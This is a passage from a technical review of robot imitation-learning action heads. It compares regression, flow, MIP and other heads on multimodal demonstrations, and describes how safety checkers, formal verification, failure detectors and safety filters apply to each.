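The table gives results for the best network for each head, so it shows what regression can achieve after some searching. The search helped regression more than flow. With the worst network for each head, averaged over the last five saved versions, flow moved the hammer in 27% of runs on the mixed data and regression in 6%. An engineer who can't try three networks may therefore be better off with flow, even if its advantage has nothing to do with modes.

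### Looking for modes in a trained flow policy

If a flow head succeeds because it keeps modes separate, its samples at an ambiguous moment should form separate groups. Pan and colleagues drew many samples from a fixed observation at moments where this seemed most likely. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the block's line of symmetry, where left and right are equivalent. In Kitchen, they used the start, when several first tasks are possible, and in the tool task, the moment just before insertion, when people pause for different lengths of time.

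In each case the samples formed one cluster, and on Push-T they all went to the same side. The researchers also estimated how well each sampled action would turn out by running the policy from it many times, and found no separate groups of good actions.

For Kitchen and the tool task, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional actions, which can distort the distances between them. A single cluster also doesn't prove that the demonstrators all did the same thing, because a flow policy that had lost a mode would look the same. This distinction doesn't matter for the usual argument, though, because a policy whose samples all go to one side isn't succeeding by keeping both.

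They next replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. In the steering example, where each sample is equally likely to be near −1 or +1, that mean would fall in the crash range more than 99.9% of the time. They also tried starting the sampler from zero noise, which in the steering example leads straight to the obstacle.

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Mean of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
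| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Using the mean lowered performance by two to four points. This test covers complete runs rather than just hand-picked moments, so it would have detected a single fork that ruined every run. It could miss a fork where averaging causes only a brief hesitation before the robot drifts to one side, which resolves the ambiguity at the next query.

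People complete the tasks in Kitchen in many different orders. Pan and colleagues recorded the order in 1,000 runs of each policy and found about as much variety with regression as with flow. Datres and colleagues found much the same, with an entropy of 3.43 bits for regression and 3.08 for flow. A regression policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so the variety must come from differences between observations. Each Kitchen observation has 30 numbers. Covering every combination of a high and a low value for each number would take 2³⁰ observations, about a billion, and the dataset has 566 demonstrations. Conflicting actions at nearly the same observation are therefore rare, and a network can learn to switch between actions as the observation changes.

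### Demonstrations from a policy that never varies

The remaining possibility is that hidden disagreements between people cause the gap on precise tasks. Pan and colleagues tested this on a tool-hanging task by replacing the human demonstrator with a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise. This policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so its demonstrations cannot contain several modes. Averaged over the three networks, flow policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded 72% of the time and regression policies 64%.

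Pan and colleagues conclude that multimodality cannot explain the full difference, since flow still leads without it. That seems right, but the gap was 20 points with the human demonstrations (78% against 58%), so more than half of it disappeared. They say that the gap narrows "somewhat" and allow that some hidden multimodality may be present. Multimodality could still matter quite a lot on this task.

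It doesn't establish that either, because the replacement demonstrator differed from a person in other ways. For example, it had no hand tremor, and it was a neural network of the same kind as the ones that later imitated it.

A second comparison on the same task, with networks half the size, helps a little here. The researchers also had the replacement demonstrator pause from time to time, to imitate a kind of multimodality common in human data, and in one dataset added noise to its movements. These are averages over the three networks and five saved versions of each:

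| Demonstrator | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Flow policy without variation | 56% | 41% | 15 points |
| The same kind of policy with pauses | 52% | 44% | 8 points |
| With pauses and noise | 49% | 38% | 11 points |

Replacing the human demonstrators again cut the gap by about half, but adding pauses did not widen it again, although it should have if modes of this kind caused the gap. Pauses are a mild test, however, because the average of "hold" and "move" is usually a slower movement in the right direction. The researchers did not add conflicting actions whose average would make the robot drop the tool.

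### MIP, a regression policy with two passes

To find out what else could explain flow's lead, Pan and colleagues built policies that had some features of a flow head but not others. The most successful was the minimal iterative policy, or MIP. It uses one network twice. The first pass proposes an action, and the second pass corrects it. Training minimises

|π(o, 0, 0) − a|² + |π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a|²

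where π is the network, a is the demonstrated action and z is Gaussian noise. The last input tells the network which pass it is making. In the second term, the network receives a slightly noisy version of the demonstrated action and learns to restore the original. When the robot is running, there is no noise:

first pass: â₀ = π(o, 0, 0)

second pass: â = π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9)

The policy always gives the same action for the same observation. It doesn't learn a distribution over actions and cannot sample from one.

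The table shows one of the three networks' success at hanging a tool. Each column gives the number of times the robot ran the network to choose an action.

| Policy | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 9 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 46% | | | |
| Noise during training only | 54% | | 55% | 52% |
| Two-stage training without noise | 31% | 33% | | |
| MIP | 50% | 74% | | |
| Flow | 32% | | 55% | 66% |

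MIP's first pass did about as well as regression, and its second pass added 24 points. Noise alone helped little, and a second pass trained without noise made results worse. Pan and colleagues explain that without noise, the second pass trains on too narrow a set of inputs to learn to correct the first pass's errors. The first pass also needs its own training target. Removing it cut success across the three networks from 80% to 42%.

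They then tested MIP on a large model by fine-tuning π₀ on all 130 LIBERO tasks. The four rows are standard groups of tasks, and the last group has the longest tasks.

| Task group | Regression, squared error | Regression, absolute error | Flow | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 92.6% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Goals | 94.6% | 88.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Spatial relations | 97.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.6% |
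| Long tasks | 78.0% | 62.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

MIP matches flow with two passes instead of ten, and squared-error regression performs almost as well. OpenVLA-OFT uses absolute error, but here that loss did worst on the long tasks, so the right regression loss evidently depends on the model and its training. π₀ learned its general skills as a flow model, so these results show that regression is enough for fine-tuning it, but not that a regression policy would have learned the same skills from the start.

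### Can MIP choose a mode?

MIP's success doesn't quite prove that a policy can do without choosing between modes, because the second pass can in principle make that choice. Suppose 60% of drivers steer right (+1) and the rest steer left (−1), and ignore the spread within each group. The first pass learns the mean, 0.2, which hits the obstacle. The second pass receives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and must infer which demonstrated action produced it. A noisy +1 is vastly more likely than a noisy −1 to produce 0.18, so the ideal output is almost exactly +1, and the vehicle passes on the right. With perfect learning, MIP would crash only if the split were within about a third of a percentage point of even, whereas ordinary regression crashes for any split between 25/75 and 75/25.

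A real network may not do this. The noise in training is small, so the second pass almost always receives values close to −0.9 or +0.9 and gets almost no training on inputs like 0.18.

Yang included MIP in a comparison of heads, and the results suggest that it often can't select a single mode. On the avoiding task, MIP and squared-error regression both always succeeded when queried every two steps and never succeeded when queried every ten. With a query every ten steps, the clustered head from *Behavior Transformers* succeeded 81% of the time and flow 49%. MIP therefore seems to be a good substitute for flow on benchmarks where averaging actions does no harm, but a risky one where it does.

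### What might explain the remaining gap

One might suspect that repeated passes let a flow head change its output more sharply from one observation to the next. Pan and colleagues show that this can't help much when there is only one mode. If the ideal velocity changes by at most L for each unit of change in the observation, and the demonstrated actions have a single, sufficiently sharp peak, the final action changes by at most

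L · √(1 + 1/κ)

where κ measures how sharp the peak is. For a Gaussian, 1/κ is the variance. One group of drivers in the steering example has a variance of 0.01, so any number of passes can raise the limit by only 0.5%. In measurements on Push-T, Kitchen and the tool task, regression was in fact the more sensitive of the two.

Their preferred explanation is "manifold adherence", a policy's tendency to keep its actions similar to the demonstrators' even after the robot has drifted into an unfamiliar situation. To measure it, they slightly disturbed the demonstrations, collected the demonstrated actions from neighbouring states, and calculated how much of the policy's action could not be reproduced by combining them. Flow and MIP had less of this error than regression. All three predicted actions about equally well on held-out demonstrations, so the difference appeared only in states away from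 the demonstrations.

The researchers conjecture that this would matter most for precise tasks because errors in some directions do much more damage than errors in others. When a robot hangs a tool on a hook, for instance, arriving slightly early is harmless, but a small sideways error makes the tool miss the hook.

A good score on this measure does not show that a policy avoids averaging. The average of two demonstrated actions is itself a combination of them, so the measure counts it as perfectly acceptable. A policy that steered at the obstacle would score well if the neighbouring demonstrations included both left and right turns. The lower error of flow and MIP must therefore come from something other than avoiding averages, which supports the researchers' view.

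Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no mechanism that would make a flow head stay closer to the demonstrators than a well-trained regression head does, and that simple arguments based on linear models do not provide one. They say they have not proved that staying close causes the higher success rates. They also note that their experiments cover only behaviour cloning, so the results do not show whether the same holds for large-scale pretraining or for policies that later improve by trial and error.

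### Predicting the benefit from the number of modes

If multimodality explained the success of generative heads, a measure of how multimodal a dataset is should predict how much a generative head will help. Yang tested this, registering the predictions before running the experiments. Multimodality did predict the benefit on the simple obstacle task, where each doubling of the number of demonstrated routes raised the advantage of sampling heads over absolute-error regression by about 33 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 44).

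The predictions failed on the benchmark tasks, including those from the robomimic suite, such as the nut, hammer and tool tasks. Across tasks, more multimodal datasets even showed a smaller advantage, the opposite of the predicted relationship, though Yang treats this result as descriptive only.

This doesn't refute the mechanism, because the prediction can fail even if the mechanism is real. Yang measured modes with a version of Datres and colleagues' estimator, so the measurement can miss the same rare forks. Counting modes also doesn't show whether their average is a bad action, which decided the outcome on the obstacle task. And the size of the advantage depends on which heads are compared. On the avoiding task, absolute-error regression did better than Yang's flow and diffusion policies but worse than the clustered one.

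The failure does limit the argument's practical use, because an engineer who knows only that a dataset contains several modes cannot yet tell whether a generative head will do better on it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small simulated datasets. Large real-robot datasets combine many operators, sites and tasks, so they could contain far more conflicts, but they also include camera images and written instructions that may show which mode applies. Datres and colleagues leave counting the modes in such datasets to future work, partly because their method needs a way to judge when two images show the same situation.

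## What a safety checker can establish for each head

Multimodality affects how to check that a robot's next action is safe. A safety checker is a procedure that decides whether a proposed action, or a whole policy, meets a stated safety condition. It can try to answer three questions: whether the action the robot is about to take is safe, how probable an unsafe action is for the current observation, and whether the policy is safe for every observation in some region. The answers depend on the action head, and a good answer to one question doesn't settle the others.

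### Is this action safe?

Checking a single action requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, but the check doesn't depend on which head produced the action. In the steering example, the model is just the rule that any command between −0.5 and 0.5 makes the robot hit the obstacle.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety checker for action chunks from diffusion and flow policies that control robots near people. The checker assumes limits on how fast a person can move and how wrong the sensors can be. It then computes everywhere the robot and the person could be over the next few moments, and tests whether the two regions overlap. One check takes 0.2 milliseconds. On three real tasks, the unchecked policies violated the safety conditions 56% of the time on average and at least once in every run. When the checker could brake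 the robot, the researchers saw no violations. The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits do, so it wouldn't cover a hand that moved faster than the stated maximum.

An action that causes no collision itself can still make one unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car already going too fast to brake in time. A car travelling at 14 metres a second that can slow by 7 metres per second each second needs 14 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from an obstacle and holds its speed for another tenth of a second, it has hit nothing but has only 13.6 metres left, which is too little to stop in. The checker therefore has to confirm that the robot can still stop safely after the action. Römer and colleagues' checker does this by verifying a stopping movement along with each intended movement.

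For a regression head, the checker receives the command 0 and correctly rejects it. Querying the policy again doesn't help, because the same observation gives the same command. If the vehicle stops, the observation doesn't change, so the vehicle is stuck. With a sampling head, the policy can be sampled again, and in this example nearly every draw is safe.

The checker has to examine the action that the robot will carry out. Suppose a mixture head puts 60% of its weight on +1 and 40% on −1, and a cyclist now blocks the left-hand side (−1). The most probable command, +1, passes the check, but if the policy samples its command, it turns towards the cyclist 40% of the time. If the checker examines the mean instead, it rejects the policy because a command of 0.2 would steer into the obstacle, even though the policy almost never gives such a command. The policy should therefore sample first, and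 the robot should carry out the same sample that the checker approved. Any later processing requires a new check. For instance, temporal ensembling can average an approved left-hand chunk and an approved right-hand chunk into one that causes a collision.

Engineers can make a sampler repeatable by fixing its random seed. They can then reproduce a crash or regenerate exactly the action they checked. But a fixed seed doesn't make the policy safer, since a bad draw will recur whenever the same situation does. Giving the sampler the same noise at every query turns it into a policy with one action per observation. In the steering example, noise of +0.5 would send every vehicle right, and noise of exactly zero would send every vehicle into the obstacle. An engineer who tries 100 noise values and keeps the best one should test it again in new situations, because the best of 100 results is partly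 luck.

### How probable is an unsafe action?

With a regression head, the probability of an unsafe action for a given observation is either zero or one. The other heads can give probabilities in between, and how easily a checker can calculate them depends on the head.

A mixture head provides a formula for the collision risk, which is about 3 in 10 million in the steering example with widths of 0.1. Calculating it takes one run of the network and almost no further work. For an action chunk, a collision usually depends on all the commands together, and no simple formula gives the risk. The checker can still estimate the risk with little computation by drawing thousands of chunks from the same mixture, because the network has to run only once.

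With a discretised head, the checker can compute the exact risk for a single command by adding up the probabilities of the unsafe bins. These are the 86 of the 256 steering bins whose centres are in the crash range.

Adding up the probabilities in each dimension separately isn't enough when safety depends on a combination of dimensions. For the drivers who either swerve at full speed or brake and keep straight, the probability of keeping straight is 50%, and so is the probability of full speed. The probability of keeping straight at full speed could then be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%, which is right only for a head that draws the two dimensions independently. An autoregressive head could reduce the probability of this combination to zero without changing the separate probabilities. It also gives the probability of any particular sequence, but ten steering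 commands already have about 10²⁴ possible sequences, far too many to add up.

A diffusion or flow head has no list of probabilities to add up, so the usual method is to draw samples and count collisions. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no collision in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, the checker needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995

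or about 3,000 draws without a collision. If one of the 3,000 does collide, the 95% limit rises to about 0.16%. Confirming a risk as low as the mixture's 3 in 10 million would take about 10 million clean draws. At the 0.1 seconds per chunk that Chi and colleagues reported for Diffusion Policy, even 3,000 draws take five minutes if the computer makes them one after another. A graphics card can make many at once, but the result applies to just one observation, and the next observation needs new draws.

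Sampling can easily miss rare failures. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) ran a million random simulations of a quadcopter controller near an obstacle and found seven collisions. A test of 3,000 simulations would have had about a 2% chance of finding any.

A possible alternative is to calculate the risk with guaranteed error limits. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute a range that is certain to contain the probability that a network with a random input gives a safe output. They divide the inputs into regions that are definitely safe, definitely unsafe or undecided, and keep subdividing the undecided regions that matter most. With the observation fixed, a flow head's only random input is its starting noise, so the problem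 has the same form. But Li and colleagues tested much smaller networks, including a rocket-landing controller and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

These figures describe the commands the model produces, and the actual collision risk may differ. If worn steering parts make the vehicle's turns vary around each centre with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the risk is about 4.8%, not 3 in 10 million. If the obstacle is wider than the checker believes, so that commands between −0.75 and 0.75 hit it, the risk is 0.6% even with perfect steering. Drawing more samples from the policy wouldn't reveal either mistake.

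A small risk at each query can also add up to a large one over a run. A policy with a 0.1% risk at each of 100 independent queries has a 9.5% chance of at least one unsafe action. Engineers can instead estimate the risk per run directly by sampling whole runs. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes tests of this kind, which give two upper bounds. One is on how often runs violate the safety condition, and the other is on the chance that the first bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Both apply to the distribution of starting situations in the test, so a policy can have a low violation rate and still fail every time in an uncommon situation.

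### When the demonstrations include a rare unsafe habit

A generative head that imitates faithfully also imitates mistakes. Suppose 1% of the demonstrated actions at a certain kind of corner cut it dangerously close, and the robot passes 100 such corners in a run. If the policy draws independently each time, the chance that it cuts at least one corner is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The demonstrations may have been much safer than this. If one careless driver in a hundred cut every corner and the others cut none, only 1% of demonstrated runs included cut corners. A policy that can't tell which driver it is imitating samples again at each corner, so most of its runs include a cut corner. A policy that chose once per run and kept to its choice, as ElevateHead does with routes, would cut corners in only about 1% of runs.

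Some training losses lead a policy to give a rare action more probability than it has in the demonstrations. If two actions are split 99/1 in the data, the focal loss in *Behavior Transformers*, with γ = 2, is lowest when the policy gives the rarer action a probability of about 15%.

Regression does well when careless actions are rare. If 99% of the demonstrations steer at 1 and the careless 1% steer at 0.4, the average is 0.994, which is close to the careful action. Choosing the most probable bin or mixture component removes the careless action entirely, and choosing the densest of many diffusion samples removes it in nearly every case. But these methods discard rare actions whether or not they are unsafe, so they can also remove a useful recovery movement.

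Testers need to sample the policy's action at a corner about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an action that the policy takes 1% of the time. Searching the demonstrations for unsafe actions may be easier, provided someone can state what counts as unsafe.

### Is the policy safe over a whole region?

Formal verification tries to prove that a policy is safe for every situation in a region instead of testing a sample of them. For a policy that gives one action per observation, the proof usually takes four steps:

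1. Draw a box around all the states in which the robot might start.
2. Calculate a range that is certain to contain every action the policy could give for those states.
3. Use the robot's equations of motion to calculate a new box that is certain to contain every state it could reach with those actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the guarantee has to last. If the robot can't touch anything unsafe on the way from one box to the next, the policy is safe.

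Kresse and colleagues make step 2 easy by using controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one fixed action to each cell. Discretised heads divide the actions instead. The boxes are deliberately too large, so a successful proof holds for the real system, but a proof may fail only because of the boxes' size. Kresse and colleagues point out that for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can decide safety exactly in every case.

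If a continuous regression policy steers left of an obstacle at one end of a region and right of it at the other, it must steer into the obstacle somewhere in between, so no correct verifier can approve it for the whole region. A head that always chooses the most probable mode can jump from −1 (left) to +1 (right), so it might pass.

A verifier cannot prove that a policy that samples will never give an unsafe command. A Gaussian's tails cover every possible command, and a standard discretised head gives every bin a nonzero probability. A continuous sampler that uses both sides of the obstacle has some noise value that leads into it. A verifier can at most establish an upper limit on the risk across the region. This seems most practical for a mixture, because the weights, centres and widths are ordinary network outputs. Suppose a verifier proves that throughout a region every centre lies at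 least 0.9 from zero and no width exceeds 0.1. The risk of a collision is then at most about 3 in 100,000 for every observation there.

Flow and diffusion heads are harder to verify because verifiers often enclose the possible actions in a single convex shape, and any convex shape that contains −1 and +1 also contains 0. The verifier then reports a possible collision even if the policy never outputs 0. It can split the noise into positive and negative values and enclose each set of actions separately, but it will still have difficulty with noise values near zero.

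Randomised smoothing avoids some of this work. It adds noise to the observation many times, averages the policy's outputs, and guarantees a limit on how far small changes to the observation can move the result. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) tests smoothing on a policy with several modes, using a simulated quadrotor that could fly through either of two gaps between obstacles. The policy had a Gaussian-mixture head but was trained by reinforcement learning, not from demonstrations. Out of 100 flights in one simulation, the original policy crashed in 36, and a smoothed version that first discarded outliers crashed in 41. A version that grouped the outputs by mode and averaged only within each group crashed in 10. The guarantee covers each output of the smoothed policy separately, so it doesn't show that a whole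 flight is safe.

Network size is another obstacle. Nath and colleagues say that verification tools can handle a few hundred neurons, while generative planners often have millions. Even for a planner with 756 neurons, the computed set of reachable states grew without limit, even though the actual paths stayed close together.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, leave the large image encoder out of the formal calculation. They compress its output to 32 numbers, measure how much those numbers change when the camera moves slightly, and calculate the range of actions that a small flow-matching policy can produce in response. During training, they penalise the policy if this range is wide. They then measured the policy's actual response to camera shifts of up to one degree and one millimetre in each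 direction. The limit that should contain the largest change in action in 99% of cases fell from 0.191 to 0.111 (median of three training runs).

That result limits how far a camera shift moves the action, but it doesn't show that the original action was safe. If the same limit applied to the steering example, a command of +1 would stay above 0.88 and miss the obstacle, while a command of 0 would stay below 0.12 and hit it. The study doesn't cover random sampling, because its policy gives one fixed chunk for each observation. The 99% figure comes from measured runs. The formally calculated range was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change a deliberate search found, and more than 500 times as wide for policies without the special training.

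Nath and colleagues verify individual plans instead of the generator that produces them. They take one plan from the generator and use a small neural network (two layers of eight neurons in most tests) to steer the robot along it. Because the plan is fixed, the verifier only has to analyze the small network and the robot's motion. They repeat this to build a library of verified plans. At run time, the generator proposes a new plan and the robot follows the most similar one in the library.

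In tests with a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe when the robot carried them out directly, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller followed them. The researchers could certify plans from the library as safe for every starting state in the chosen region, but the library keeps only the plans that pass, so this doesn't mean all 126 were safe. The proof also assumes known obstacles, limited disturbances and an accurate model of the robot's motion. The proof took about two minutes per plan for this quadcopter and 36 minutes for one moving in three dimensions.

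The library can preserve several modes, and in one test it contained routes both above and below an obstacle. Including rare routes takes a larger library. If plans close to a given route make up 10% of the generator's output, 30 draws are enough for a 95% chance of including one, according to Nath and colleagues' bound.

Verification can also be combined with sampling. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) samples 2,000 starting states for a lane-keeping car, applies a formal verifier to each, and uses the results to bound the share of unsafe states in the whole starting region. If all 2,000 passed, at least 99.85% of starting states would be safe, with 95% confidence. The proof covers each sampled state completely, but up to 0.15% of the starting states could still be unsafe, and they could all lie in one part of the region.

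The table summarises what a checker can establish for each head.

| Head | This action | Risk for this observation | A whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Check the only output. If it fails, the policy will repeat it. | Zero or one | Proof possible for small networks, unless the output has to cross an unsafe range |
| Mixture | Check the command drawn, not the mean or the likeliest one. | Formula for one command, cheap sampling for a chunk | Upper limit on risk, from limits on the centres, widths and weights |
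| Discretised | Check all the drawn bins together. | Sum for one command. For a chunk, depends on how the head links the bins. | Upper limit on risk, from limits on the unsafe bins |
| Diffusion or flow | Check the finished chunk. | About 3,000 clean draws for a limit of 0.1% | Currently practical for very small networks or for individual plans |

### A wide spread can mean several good choices

A policy's samples can differ because several actions are good, so a wide spread is an unreliable warning that the policy has not learned what to do. In the steering example, the samples have a standard deviation of about 1 because there are two good routes. A robot that stopped whenever its samples differed would stop there, even though it could take either route. On an unfamiliar road, the samples might all be close to the same bad command, and the robot would keep going.

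Engineers can try to separate the two cases by training several networks on the same data. The total variance of their outputs then splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each network + variance of the networks' means

Suppose five mixture networks each learn both sides of the obstacle equally well. Each predicts commands with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1.01, so the total variance is also about 1.01, and none of it comes from disagreement between networks. On an unfamiliar road, each network might predict a narrow range of commands with a variance of 0.01, with the five ranges centred on −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The total variance is then 0.51, nearly all of it from disagreement. A checker that used only the total variance would rate the unfamiliar road as less concerning than the obstacle.

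Checking whether separately trained networks disagree doesn't detect averaging collapse. Five regression networks trained on an even split of left and right turns would all steer close to 0, so they would agree with one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also notes that methods that measure epistemic uncertainty directly, as this one does, take considerable computing power and may not suit diffusion policies.

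Hiding a real spread is also dangerous. Figueiredo and colleagues tested predictions of whether another driver would turn across a car's path or wait. The car drove on only if the predicted chance of waiting was above 95%, and a decision counted as risky if both vehicles went. Over 200 cases, decisions were risky in 7.5% when the predictions were averaged, 16.5% when they were averaged after discarding outliers, and 2.5% when the two possibilities were kept separate. Averaging did worse because the averaged predictions often looked certain when the other driver's choice was still open.

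### Detecting failures while the robot is running

A failure detector monitors a run for signs that something is going wrong. In the usual design, described in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the detector computes a score from the latest observations and actions, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that engineers have set using successful runs.

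For example, engineers might record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these. A new successful run of the same kind would then have at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This limit does not guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of failures. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 80 of them, it misses 20 failures and raises, on average, up to 45 false alarms among the 900 successful runs.

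*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) presents an early failure detector for this kind of policy. It compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, and uses a separate vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. The detector compares distributions of many samples because comparing single samples would cause false alarms at a fork, where a policy may draw left and then right. If both distributions are evenly split between left and right, they match. The distribution changes once the robot commits to a side, even in a successful run, so the threshold has to allow for that.

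FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learns its score from successful runs alone. SAFE, also from 2025, predicts failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model, so it needs access to those features as well as examples of failed runs.

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) predict failure from the action chunks and the task, so they don't need access to the policy's internals. They report that the chunks often show hesitation or drift before a person could see the failure. On unseen tasks, ActProbe led by 9.0% in early-detection ROC-AUC, the chance that a failing run scores higher than a successful one. It also improved a combined measure of accuracy and earliness by 12.7%, averaged over several policies and benchmarks. In the paper's main illustration, SAFE raises an alarm only after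 the failure has happened, but researchers with a competing method chose that example.

*Rewind-IL* (2026) again compares overlapping chunks to detect failures, and needs no additional training. According to the paper, earlier detectors need examples of failure, raise alarms at harmless changes, or stop the robot without helping it recover. When Rewind-IL detects a failure, it moves the robot back to an earlier state that it has verified as safe and restarts the policy from there.

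A detector that relied only on consistency would miss a regression policy that steers steadily at the obstacle. The policy's action chunks would agree with each other, so comparing them would raise no alarm before the crash.

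## Rejecting or changing an unsafe action

When a proposed action fails the check, a safety filter can get another action from the policy, alter the proposed one, or stop the robot. The choice depends partly on the action head. A regression head outputs only one action per observation, so the filter can only alter that action or stop the robot. Other heads let the filter sample alternative actions or edit the action probabilities.

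Engineers can also train a policy to avoid unsafe actions, but *VLSA* (2025) points out that such training typically treats safety as a penalty weighed against other rewards, so it doesn't enforce a hard limit when the robot is running.

### The nearest safe action

The simplest filter carries out the safe action closest to the proposal:

a_safe = argmin over a in S of |a − a_proposed|²

where S is the set of actions that pass the check. In the steering example, S contains the commands up to −0.5 and those from 0.5 upwards. A proposal of +1 is already in S, so the filter leaves it alone. A proposal of 0 is equally far from −0.5 and +0.5. If sensor noise turns it into 0.01, the filter steers at +0.5, and if noise turns it into −0.01, the filter steers at −0.5. A difference of 0.02 in the proposal has become a difference of 1 in the command.

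Switching sides is a serious problem for a regression policy that has averaged the two sides, because its proposals stay close to 0 during the approach. If noise decides the sign independently at each query, the filtered commands can nearly cancel out, and the vehicle still drives almost straight at the obstacle. The filter has then caused mode switching in a policy that had only one output per observation. A checker that looked only at the next command could approve each one. To prevent the switching, the filter can keep to the side it chose first while that side remains safe.

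If S isn't empty, the filter's output always passes the check, so its safety depends on how accurate the checker's model is. But the filter moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, where there is no margin for error. Samples from a single wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle often fall in the crash range, and the filter would move half of these to exactly −0.5 and half to exactly +0.5. Samples from a well-trained mixture head hardly ever fall there, so the filter would barely change the policy's behaviour.

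### Drawing again

With a head that samples, the filter can reject an unsafe action and draw another. If 40% of samples are unsafe, ten independent draws all fail with probability

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 queries. The filter needs an average of 1.7 draws to find a safe action. The accepted actions follow the policy's own distribution with the unsafe part removed:

p(a | safe) = p(a) / P(safe), for a in S

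Rejecting unsafe samples doesn't change the relative probabilities of the safe actions. If 40% of samples are unsafe because a cyclist blocks the left, every accepted sample goes right, and the right-hand commands have the same distribution as before.

Redrawing may not produce a safe action in time, so the robot needs a fallback action for when all ten draws fail. This happens at least once in about 1% of runs with 100 queries each. If 95% of samples are unsafe, all ten draws fail on 60% of queries.

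Redrawing also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the checker wrongly approves 1% of unsafe actions and always approves safe ones. When 40% of proposals are unsafe, about 0.7% of the accepted actions are unsafe. When 99% of proposals are unsafe, about half of the accepted actions are. A long series of rejections is therefore a reason to stop the robot rather than trust the first action that passes.

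A mixture head can avoid some of these draws. If a component lies entirely on the blocked side, the filter sets its weight to zero and rescales the others, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 1 and 0. This works best when each component covers one mode. If only part of a component is unsafe, removing the whole component also discards safe actions. The filter still has to check the sampled command, because the tails of the remaining components can reach the blocked side.

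### Masking tokens

With a discretised head, the filter can set the probability of each unsafe bin to zero and rescale the rest. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, prove that this is the smallest possible change, as measured by KL divergence. Let p be the original distribution, p* the masked and rescaled one, and q any distribution that uses only safe actions. Then

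KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) − log P(safe)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the other is smallest when q equals p*. The minimum total is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats, when 40% of the probability is removed, and 4.6 nats when 99% is removed.

Masking is easy for one steering command and harder when safety depends on several numbers together. In the earlier example, drivers either swerve at full speed or brake and keep straight. "Full speed" and "straight" are unsafe only in combination, so with independent bins there is no single bin to mask. An autoregressive head can choose the speed first, and the filter can then mask "straight" if the speed is high. Each of FAST's compressed tokens affects the whole chunk, so the filter generally can't check the commands until the chunk is complete.

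*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies masking to robots that navigate indoors by choosing from a short list of movements. An engineer writes a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system changes over time. The rule might forbid the robot from entering an area, or from returning to a room once it has left. For each candidate movement, a simple motion model predicts the next position, and the method masks the movement if adding that position to the path so far would break the rule. The robot is guaranteed to obey the rule only if the motion model is correct. If the model is slightly wrong, the method can permit a movement that breaks the rule or forbid one that doesn't.

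A softer version raises the score of each movement according to how well it satisfies the rule:

new score = old score + β · exp(α · r)

The margin r is positive if the movement satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't, and α and β set the strength. If two equally likely movements have margins of 0.5 and −0.5, then with α = β = 1 the robot still picks the one that breaks the rule 26% of the time. Raising β to 5 reduces this to 0.5%. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately keep these probabilities above zero, because a movement that the model wrongly classifies as unsafe may be the best one available. The softer version therefore can't guarantee that the robot follows the rule.

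They object to filtering after sampling because it can favour safe actions to which the policy gave low probability, and can leave the policy's internal state inconsistent with what the robot did. That criticism is fair when the filter substitutes a different action, but drawing complete chunks until one passes gives exactly the distribution they describe as ideal, the policy's own distribution conditional on obeying the rule. Masking one token at a time doesn't always give that distribution. Suppose half of all chunks start to the left, and 99% of those later hit a parked van, while every chunk that starts to the right is safe. If whole chunks are redrawn, the robot goes left about 1% of the time. With masking, if nothing rules out the first left token, it still goes left half the time, and the policy is then forced into a continuation it would rarely have sampled.

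### Safe actions that lead to dead ends

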